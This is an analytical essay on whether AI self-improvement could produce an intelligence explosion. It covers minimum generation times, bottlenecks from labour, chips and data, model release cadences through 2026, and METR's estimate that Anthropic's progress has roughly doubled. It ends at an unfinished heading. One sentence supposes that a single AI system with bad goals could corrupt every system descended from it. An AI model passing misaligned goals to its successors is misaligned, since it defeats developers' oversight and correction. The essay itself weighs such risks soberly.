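Ord thinks AI could shorten every loop, whether it now takes seconds (scaffolds), months (pretraining) or decades (chip-making technology), but only down to some minimum. The loops that are already fast cover only a small part of what makes an AI system better at research.

If no generation can take less than some minimum time, capability grows fastest when every generation takes that minimum. At that pace, capability grows linearly if each generation adds a fixed amount and exponentially if each adds a fixed percentage. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible.

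Suppose the first generation takes 180 days and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Without a floor, the total is

180 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 900 days,

so infinitely many generations fit into about two and a half years. Now suppose that no generation can take less than 30 days. The first nine generations are unaffected and take 779 days. The tenth would have taken 24 days but takes 30, and so does every one after it. Four of these fit into the remaining 121 days, which makes 13 generations by day 900.

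| Day | Generations completed without a floor | With a 30-day floor |
|---|---|---|
| 780 | 9 | 9 |
| 850 | 12 | 11 |
| 880 | 17 | 12 |
| 890 | 20 | 12 |
| 899 | 30 | 12 |
| 900 | infinitely many | 13 |

The cases are identical for more than two years, and on day 850 they differ by only one generation. Nearly all the generations that the floor rules out would have come in the last few weeks.

Ord divides an explosion of this kind into phases, numbered from zero. The last column applies them to the example, assuming that each generation doubles capability:

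| Phase | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research, and capability grows exponentially | about fourfold a year |
| 1 | AI shortens the generation time, so growth accelerates | generations shrink from 180 days to 30 |
| 2 | The generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again, but much faster | about 4,600-fold a year |
| 3 | Capability nears a ceiling, and growth levels off | depends on the ceiling |

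On this view, the models that predict a singularity could describe the accelerating progress of phase 1 well but overestimate how long the acceleration would last.

### When a floor makes a difference

Every physical process takes some time, so in one sense Ord's conclusion is bound to be true. A floor of one second would rule out a singularity just as surely as a floor of one month. The important question is how long the shortest possible generation is, and the theorem can't answer it. Here is the same example with different floors:

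| Shortest possible generation | Generations completed by day 900 | By one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 8 | 12 |
| 30 days | 13 | 25 |
| 14 days | 16 | 42 |
| 1 day | 28 | 393 |

Reducing the minimum generation time from 30 days to one only about doubles the number of generations up to day 900, but it allows about thirty times as many in the following year. A rough guess about the minimum is therefore enough to forecast the start of an explosion, but forecasting how it continues requires a more precise estimate.

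A ceiling on capability can also make the floor nearly irrelevant. Davidson and Houlden's median guess was that software had room for 11 more years of progress at the recent rate. If each generation brought one year's worth, the eleventh would reach the ceiling. In the example, that would happen on day 823 without a floor and on day 839 with a 30-day floor. If the ceiling were 30 generations away instead, the floor would delay reaching it by about 17 months, so the floor protects people most when AI has the furthest to rise.

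The ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence. Ord suggests that an explosion might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or when the available training data lacks information the AI needs. Even the best possible reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things.

Some measures of capability could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If an AI system goes from making one mistake in a hundred tasks to making none, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its success rate only rises from 99% to 100%. Ord notes that METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on how long a task an AI system can complete, behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or having original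 ideas. So whether a curve has a singularity can depend on the measure, although switching between a measure and its logarithm makes no difference.

#### Larger steps

A floor on generation time limits how often capability rises, but not by how much. Growth in Phase 2 is exponential only because Ord assumes each generation multiplies capability by the same factor. If a more capable AI system gets more done in 30 days than its predecessor did, that factor could keep growing, and so could the growth rate.

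Li and colleagues, who cite Ord's paper, prove that a fixed deployment delay, however short, prevents a singularity in their model, which uses Jones's equation. This agrees with Ord's remark that a continuous equation with a fixed delay cannot produce one. But if the returns parameter r is above 1, growth never settles into an exponential. With Chan and colleagues' central values and a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, capability that had reached 10 times its starting level would reach 100 times that level after about six months, 10,000 times after 13 months and 100 million times after 19 months.

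Whether phase 2 is steady therefore depends on r, and a minimum generation time doesn't settle it alone. If r stays above 1, the minimum prevents a singularity, but growth is still almost as hard to keep up with until it reaches a ceiling. If the growing difficulty of finding ideas cancels the benefit of better researchers, steady exponential growth is a reasonable description of phase 2.

Ord warns against taking comfort from the absence of a singularity. Even a steady tenfold pace would bring a decade of progress each year. AI capabilities might then outrun safety research, companies' deliberations and society's ability to respond. A single AI system with bad goals could also corrupt every system descended from it, whatever the pace of progress.

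#### Quick loops in place of slow ones

A company could avoid a long minimum generation time if quick loops could replace slow ones, but a quick loop whose gains run out can't do this. Suppose an agent redesigns its scaffold every day, and the first redesign makes it 10% more productive, the next 5%, and the next 2.5%. After a week or so it is about 21% more productive, and further redesigns achieve almost nothing. This quick loop fails the theorem's boundlessness condition because its total gains are finite. When a better model arrives, the agent can make a new round of improvements. The quick loop therefore makes the improvement from each generation larger, but the slow loop still determines how often new generations appear.

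Ord expects quick loops to behave roughly this way, but that is his judgment, and he has no measurements of how soon their gains run out. One of the forecasting mistakes he lists in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* is assuming that AI research is just programming. If it were, an AI system that rewrote code quickly could do everything in the quick loop.

Post-training is a more plausible substitute for slower loops. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the minimum generation time would, for several generations, be the length of the shortest useful round of post-training. AI 2027 assumes something even faster, with daily updates to Agent-2. Li and colleagues say their proof does not cover a model with an additional loop that takes effect immediately, so it cannot settle whether improvements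 of this kind would bring back the singularity. Ord's theorem does apply if each improvement takes at least some minimum time, but a minimum of one day would barely limit the pace.

Progress can also shift from a faster feedback loop to a slower one. Davidson and colleagues describe an explosion that requires AI to improve chip technology as well as software. If an explosion used up its software gains and then continued through better chips, its later generations would take longer than its earlier ones. A company's shortest generation time could therefore come in the middle of the process, with the lower limit rising afterwards as progress came to depend on slower work.

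### Recognising an explosion from inside it

The theorem's conditions concern the whole future of the loop, so no measurement over a limited period can show whether they hold. In the 900-day example, an observer on day 779 would have seen nine generations, each 20% shorter than the last, but could not have told from the lengths of those generations whether a floor on generation time was about to stop the trend.

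A rising growth rate doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. Ord considers a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In models based on Jones's equation, this would be a sign of a coming singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability after t months would be about e^(0.05t²) times its starting value. That is roughly 1,300 times after a year, and it remains finite at every later date.

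Ord would still count some local measurements as evidence. If doubling capability more than doubles the speed of improvement, an explosion is more likely, though a later change in the returns could stop it. The measurements are also noisy, and near the boundary between explosive and ordinary growth a tiny difference decides the outcome. He therefore recommends also looking at how the returns are changing, and at how quickly and how far developers can reduce the generation time.

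Li and colleagues calculate how much warning an observer could get under ideal conditions. The observer sees every new idea arrive, knows the initial rate of ideas, and only has to choose between steady progress and one known rate of acceleration. The model uses Chan and colleagues' central values and has no deployment delay, so it ends in a singularity. If each idea improves software by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas to decide with a 5% risk of error. These take about six and a half months to arrive on average, which leaves about ten months before the singularity. If each idea doubles the quality of software, nine ideas are enough, but they take about 17 months to arrive, which leaves less than two months.

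Progress in a few large steps gives much less warning than progress in many small ones, even if the average pace is similar at first. Outsiders would get less warning than an ideal observer because they see public releases instead of ideas, often months late, and don't know what rate of acceleration to look for.

This is a good reason for governments to require developers to report their generation times, as Ord proposes. In the 900-day example, the reports would show the times falling from 180 days to 144, then to 115, long before capability reached any extreme level. But they would reveal a floor only once the company reached it. Separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning could give earlier notice. For example, if a company's total fell from 180 days to 60 while pretraining stayed at 25, outsiders would know that most of the gain had come from other stages, and that the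 total could not fall below 25 days unless pretraining became faster or the company stopped repeating it.

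## Reasons the intervals may stay long, and the replies

A floor on generation time matters only if progress becomes fast enough to reach it. The argument that AI research will get that fast rests on four premises:

1. AI labour becomes abundant, because AI can do most research tasks and the available chips can run many copies of it.
2. Progress depends mainly on labour, so more of it means faster progress.
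3. Improvements reach the next model quickly.
4. Good ideas don't become harder to find so fast that they cancel out the extra labour.

Critics dispute all four. But even a sound objection may have little bearing on how often new systems appear, because a company whose research slows down can keep its schedule and accept smaller improvements. It can't do this if a step takes a fixed time and the next stage can't start until that step is finished.

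### Tasks that only people can do

The usual growth equation treats research labour as a single quantity. As Tadepalli points out, this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks and assumes that extra work on one task cannot fully make up for too little on another.

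In this model, AI progress speeds up research by increasing the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) and the amount of work a given stock of chips can do on those tasks (efficiency). An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, research has to wait for people to do the rest. The company also gains little if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, because it has to spread the same chips over more work.

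With unlimited AI labour, the most research a company could do is

maximum output = output of people alone ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily work on one task substitutes for work on another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, automating half the tasks could raise output no more than sixfold, while automating 90% could raise it about 370-fold. If the 26% of Anthropic's research work that AI did with only high-level supervision in August 2026 were the automated share, the limit would be a little over twofold.

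To estimate how fast capability is improving, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He credits 46% of the growth in time horizons to software. For efficiency, he combines four estimates into a yearly gain of about 2.5-fold, barely faster than the 2.4-fold growth in research staff. The returns below play the same role as r, so progress accelerates only if both are above 1:

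| | Capability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of returns | 3.45 | 1.07 |
| 95% range | 0.60 to 8.22 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Share of simulations above 1 | 85% | 56% |

Both exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency alone prevents an explosion in 37%, and capability alone in 7%. On these estimates, AI is taking over research tasks fast enough, and the more likely obstacle is the cost of running it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues similarly that tasks only people can do hold back growth in the whole economy unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

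The capability estimate depends on whether 96 METR tasks represent AI research. The capability returns fall to about 1.4 if long projects make up as much of research as Tadepalli's most pessimistic assumption allows, and by about the same amount if tasks cannot substitute for one another at all. With both assumptions, the returns are only about 0.5, and people's share of the work would hold back an explosion. His model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and any AI that chooses research directions better than the best human researchers.

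A shortage of human labour mainly shrinks the gain per generation, but it also lengthens the generation time when people have to act before the next stage can begin, for example by deciding whether to scale up a design. People at OpenAI still made those decisions in September 2026. If each decision took them two weeks, adding AI labour would not shorten that delay.

### Experiments need chips

Extra AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Critics argue that once AI has cut the compute each experiment needs as far as possible, finding harder ideas will take more experiments than the chips can run.

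Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection with a standard formula from economics. If research labour L and research chips C both start at 1, then

speed of progress = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ).

The value of ρ determines how well labour can replace chips. If it is negative and the number of chips stays the same, progress can never become more than 2^(1 ÷ |ρ|) times as fast, however much labour the company adds:

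| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | no limit |

Estimates from other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, and a well-known one for American manufacturing is about −0.4. Forethought expects AI research to lie between −0.2 and 0. The industrial estimates come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold change extrapolates far beyond the data. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In AI research, better algorithms let experiments need less compute, and a good researcher can stop a failing experiment early or learn the same thing from a smaller one.

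These are good reasons to doubt the lowest values, but they don't show that the value is close to zero. Forethought says the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little early in an explosion. The table only partly supports this, because with a thousand times the labour, progress is already three times slower at −0.2 than at 0. Forethought's own estimate is cautious, with a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

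#### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour replaces chips in AI research. They looked at how the ratio of chips to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed from 2014 to 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A large response implies that companies can easily replace one with the other. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. A value above 1 means that chips and labour are good substitutes, and zero means that extra labour is useless without extra chips.

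Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity depended on how they counted experiments. It was 2.58 when they used total research computing power, and −0.10 when they used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both estimates use the same 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which makes the second estimate especially fragile.

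Forethought has a good reply to the claim that near-frontier experiments are essential for algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson says a key point of disagreement is whether improvements found on small models still work on large ones. Methods like mixture of experts are the difficult case because their benefit may not show up in small tests.

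In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill assume a middle value for ρ of 0. They estimate that chips account for about two thirds of research spending, so labour contributes only a third as much to progress as the simplest models assume. This divides their estimates of r by three and puts all of them below 1. Progress would still speed up when AI took over the research, but it would not keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

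#### Choosing better experiments

A company can also get more from its chips by choosing experiments better. *AI 2027* relies on this, and acknowledges that research would otherwise face "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks" (quoted in Mahajan and colleagues, *TastyBench*, 2025).

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how good AI has become at this with eight open-ended research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI model or human expert being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Each attempt had one H100 chip and 40 hours of computing time. At least two of the 24 experts tried each task, and the best human attempt was the standard for comparison.

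Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best experts 2.3 times as fast (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Until December 2025, the best models' speed relative to the experts doubled every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled about every three months.

Each attempt ran one experiment at a time on one chip, so the result measures time saved on the same hardware, which makes it unusually relevant to generation times. If the invented company worked on one model at a time and saved the same share of research time, its three months of research before each design would take about 39 days. The full cycle would fall from twelve months to a little over ten, because training, testing and deployment would still take nine.

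The models' final scores have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. So TasteVal is better evidence that AI could shorten the research stage than that it could make each generation a much bigger improvement.

The tasks were also easier to judge than much frontier research, since each had a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's speed fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. However, the experts had been able to see their scores, and four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. This could waste a three-month training run if a company chose the run's design based on a lucky result.

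None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the test provides little evidence about whether people or AI are better at inventing new methods.

Their results substantially change forecasts. In the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August settings, research taste alone keeps progress accelerating in 51% of simulations. Using the TasteVal trend raises that to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that AI's judgment about frontier experiments improves as quickly as its judgment about experiments on one chip.

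A chip shortage mostly reduces how much each generation improves, since a company can finalize its next design on schedule after running fewer experiments. The shortage lengthens the time between generations if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many researchers like Alec Radford couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. If a design needs five week-long tests in sequence, the research stage lasts at least five weeks. Better judgment might reduce the five tests to two, but extra researchers alone would not.

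### Data for the next model

Besides time for retraining, a company needs data that can teach the next model the right skills. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of such data would slow each step but not stop progress from accelerating.

The amount of training data is a smaller concern than its quality, because better algorithms often need less data to reach the same ability and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Developers now improve quality by filtering internet data, paying experts to demonstrate their work and building practice tasks from real software. These methods all rely on skills that people already have. Once AI surpasses the best human experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist, which takes a lot of computation and therefore many chips.

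Forethought describes another obstacle, which it calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with current AI methods largely because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI invents a successor to those methods, there will be no similar body of material about it. Current models learn much less from a few examples than people do, so a handful of AI-written papers would not be enough to teach them the new approach. An AI that matches human researchers on current methods might therefore fall behind them after inventing new ones.

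Forethought argues that neither problem would stop the acceleration, because each would slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 100, 75 and 56 days. If the lack of data makes each take 50% longer, they take 150, 113 and 84 days, and each is still a quarter shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

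The weak point is the assumption that the handicap stays constant. In the example, the acceleration would disappear if the handicap grew by a third with every step, perhaps because each new method was further from anything people had written about. Forethought instead expects the handicap to disappear once AI researchers find ways to learn from fewer examples. That is plausible, because human brains show that such learning is possible, but nobody knows how long it would take.

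Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), expects a much longer delay. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that AI research involves many skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down, such as running huge computing clusters or coordinating dozens of projects. To train AI on these skills, recording experts at work might take months, the first training attempt would probably fail, and small delays like these could add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the work already depends on scarce specialists and that expanding it too quickly would "just produce slop".

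Part of this disagreement is about timing. Forethought agrees that missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. But once AI can do the research, the company can see where its own AI researchers fail and build exercises to correct those failures, without access to anyone else's workplace. Reed's stronger objection is that automated researchers may be bad at inventing new methods of learning, which the proposed solution to the data problem requires.

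Forethought concedes more about chips than about data. Losing the gains that depend on ever-larger training runs might halve r, and Forethought says this could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

A company may have to produce training data showing a new method before it can train a model to use it, which lengthens the time between generations. If it skips the method to save time, the next model comes sooner but improves less. AI systems can write many examples at once, so with enough chips the delay might be short. Recording a six-month project still takes six months, but the company can do it while other models are in training.

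### Complexity and friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now helps to improve AI but expects much of the benefit to be lost. He contrasts this "lossy" process with a recursive one that keeps getting stronger. He predicts that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, for three reasons.

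One reason the intervals may stay long is that AI does best when it can optimise a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar excitement about automated model design during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but says it never changed his job.

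He also expects rapidly diminishing returns from running more agents. One researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents and perhaps some benefit from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Having AI manage the agents doesn't fully solve this, because copies of similar models tend to suggest similar ideas. Senior people at a company also still have to decide which projects get expensive chips, and they do so partly on political grounds.

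Lambert made a related case against *AI 2027* in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* in April 2025. He describes research as a messy process of examining data and following hunches. His team once found that a small set of artificial instructions unexpectedly made a model better at mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that no one could have reached by steadily improving a score.

The best answer is a long comment under that essay, by a reader who would lower the fivefold speed-up from automated programming in *AI 2027* to about threefold. But the scenario's 25-fold speed-up comes only with AI that beats the best people at all of AI research, including finding new approaches and dealing with messy data. If AI can do all of that, the messy parts of research are not a reason to doubt the 25-fold figure.

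The reply rebuts the claim that messy research rules out a large speed-up, but it doesn't show when AI will be able to do the whole job. Neither does TasteVal, where AI beat experts at research with one clear score, the kind Lambert expected it to do well, but did worse when the score was hidden. His argument about similar copies also partly holds, because even if an AI were better than any human researcher, its thousandth copy would still add less than its second.

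Cunningham and colleagues show how progress might accelerate for a while and then stall, even if AI is very good at part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by 45%. Even making that process infinitely efficient would only halve the total, unless AI also improved the other process. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new networks.

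They also estimate how strong the feedback is now. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think this figure has been rising. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that choosing experiments better could push the feedback past the threshold if AI did all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, better choices would be enough only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

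In a July 2026 note on the work, two of its co-authors at METR (2026) write that they do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Several moderate bottlenecks could still combine to prevent such an acceleration, since a company that solves one soon runs into the next.

Most of Lambert's frictions reduce the gain from each generation. Only the decisions about chips and the time needed to make many changes work together would clearly lengthen the intervals. His straight line of progress is therefore compatible with short intervals. A company could hand its research to a slightly better model every month and still progress no faster than it does today.

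## What the record up to late 2026 shows about the pace

By December 2026, people could compare the arguments about bottlenecks with nearly four years of release dates and a few measurements from inside the companies. New models were coming out far more often than in 2023, and progress at Anthropic had probably about doubled in speed. It is much harder to tell from the record how long each cycle of one AI system helping to build the next takes.

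### Release dates since 2023

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. No frontier company now waits that long. The table lists the main releases of three companies and leaves out many smaller models and updates.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude (March), Claude 2 (July) | GPT-4 (14 March), GPT-4 Turbo (November) | Gemini 1.0 (December) |
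| 2024 | Claude 3 (4 March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June, updated 22 October) | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 September) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February, updated 24 September), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 December) |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) |
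| January to June 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Mythos Preview (7 April, selected organisations), Opus 4.8 (28 May) | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (by March) |
| July to early December 2026 | Opus 5 (24 July), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Haiku 5.5 (October), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) | Gemini 4 Argon (13 October) |

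According to a chart that spread on the social network X in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic between them released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, repeats these figures and adds its own count of eight Anthropic flagships and six from OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September. That is 14 models in 265 days, or one every 19 days. The 2023 figure is also plausible, since one model every 73 days makes five in the year, which fits GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1.

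The 18-day interval is calculated correctly, but it combines releases from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 新智元's count, Anthropic released a flagship every 33 days and OpenAI every 44. The article also counts at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers. Including them shortens the interval to about six days without any company releasing models faster.

Other counts cover different developers and define a major model differently. Segreto's *The Release Clock* tracks flagship releases from seven companies. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* uses a list of 223 models from ten companies.

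| Count | Companies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart repeated by 新智元 | 2 | 73 days | not given | not given | 18 days |
| Segreto | 7 | 38 days | 29 days | 14 days | about 8 days (first half) |
| Keenable | 10 | 17 days | 7 days | 4 days | not given |

All three lists show releases becoming several times as frequent, but the interval in 2023 was 17 days on one list and 73 on another. Most of the models on the longest list did not advance the frontier. Only 27 of Keenable's 223 took the outright lead on benchmarks, or about one new leader every three and a half months between 2018 and July 2026. Some counts are looser still. The newsletter codingwithroby listed five frontier models that "shipped or came back online" in 16 days of July, including Claude Fable 5, which had returned after a 19-day government suspension.

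In the September chart, the interval between new models fell from 73 days to 18 in three years, halving about every 18 months. At that rate, the two companies would not reach one model a day until about 2032. The chart therefore doesn't support the prediction that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, drew from it, that a new model would arrive every day by early 2027.

A stricter count suggests that the increase is concentrated in a few companies. *Plotting AI model release cadence* tests a claim that the business professor Ethan Mollick made in June 2026, that even limited self-improvement should make companies release models and products more often, and that this seemed to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026, the paper counts 13 major releases by Anthropic, 11 by OpenAI, 8 by Google, 7 by Meta and 5 by DeepSeek, and finds that only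 Anthropic and OpenAI sped up. This agrees with Mollick's claim but is weak evidence that self-improvement is the cause, because Anthropic and OpenAI also compete most directly for the same customers, and a company can release more often by selling more kinds of model.

### One product line at a time

A single product line gives a cleaner measure of the pace. Since early 2026, a new version of Claude Opus has come out roughly every two months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, noted in March that Opus 4.6 had arrived only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The next two versions took 112 days in total, ending with Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Opus 5 followed 57 days later, and Opus 5.5 came another 60 days after that.

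Over the same period, Anthropic's average interval between releases across all its flagships fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second, by 新智元's count. The second figure covers only twelve weeks and about three models, so one extra launch would change it a lot. Adding product lines could raise the total number of releases while Opus kept its pace. A company that updates each of k product lines every T days releases a model every T/k days on average. Four lines on a 60-day schedule would produce a new model every 15 days, and a fifth would reduce that to 12, though each line would be updated no more often than before.

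In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, but it almost certainly spent longer than that developing them.

Anthropic's strongest widely sold models have only recently begun to appear at steady intervals. Scores on the company's capability index allow a rough comparison with 2024, when Sonnet was the leading line. The score for Opus 5.5 comes from 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), and the others are given above.

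| Stretch | New releases | Average interval | Average gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet (June 2024 to February 2025) | 2 | 124 days | 5.3 points | 15 points |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 (February to September 2026) | 4 | 57 days | 5.4 points | 34 points |

Progress was a little over twice as fast in the second stretch. The average step was almost exactly the same size, so nearly all of the difference came from shorter intervals between releases. The comparison covers two short periods and two product lines, and the score for Opus 4.6 is an estimate read from a graph. Still, it is some evidence that faster progress has so far reached customers as more frequent steps of the usual size, which a pace multiplier alone would not show. Mythos Preview, with its unusually large jump, was an exception.

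### How long the work behind a release takes

Models released two months apart can each take much longer than two months to make. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder. OpenAI released it on 23 April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT and Codex for 14 October, less than six months later. The two years are longer than the lead time because they include research from before OpenAI settled the design. OpenAI released several other models during that work.

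Two cases from the second half of 2026 suggest that the last stages of a model's development can go quickly. The first is GPT-6 Astra, which was in development when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Most Astra-class training between 20 July and 6 August served to test new security measures. OpenAI tightened the restrictions on Astra again on 7 August and released it on 3 September. If the released model had more reinforcement learning after the pause, its training ended at most about four weeks before launch.

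The August restrictions also moved work to other models. The share of chips that OpenAI gave to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of that lost capacity went to other models, so a delay to one model can speed up another.

The second case is Gemini 4. 新智元 reports that Google began pretraining it in July and called this its most ambitious pretraining yet. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, records that Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October, five months before the early end (10th percentile) of its August forecast. If pretraining began in July, and was not just announced then, Google pretrained, post-trained, tested and released the model in at most about three and a half months, compared with the invented company's lead time of nine months.

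### METR's study of Anthropic

None of these dates shows how much AI contributed. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside review of a frontier company's private records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

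METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

| Quantity | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment of the current rate, compared with the baseline | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval) |
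| The same growth under other choices of analysis | not given | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times | not given |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | perhaps 80% | substantially uncertain |

The first row is a judgment that draws on evidence METR could not publish, while the rows about the index are calculations. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in twelve months as it would previously have made in two years.

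This result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Todd reviewed the evidence in May and thought it too early to say that progress had accelerated, because Mythos Preview was a single data point and an unusually large training run might have produced it (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump at Mythos and no other change. The internal models that METR included make that reading much harder to sustain, and they raise the estimate from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which answers Todd's doubt about the size of the training run.

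The figure of 1.4 times for all developers is the hardest to reconcile with METR's conclusion. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the apparent acceleration only corrects for a low starting point. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would distort a comparison that mixes them. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

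However, a doubling over METR's baseline is a doubling of a rate that was already high by earlier standards. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, and most of that acceleration falls within the baseline period. The earlier acceleration also shows that a new training method can speed up progress without AI doing the research.

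#### How much of it is due to AI

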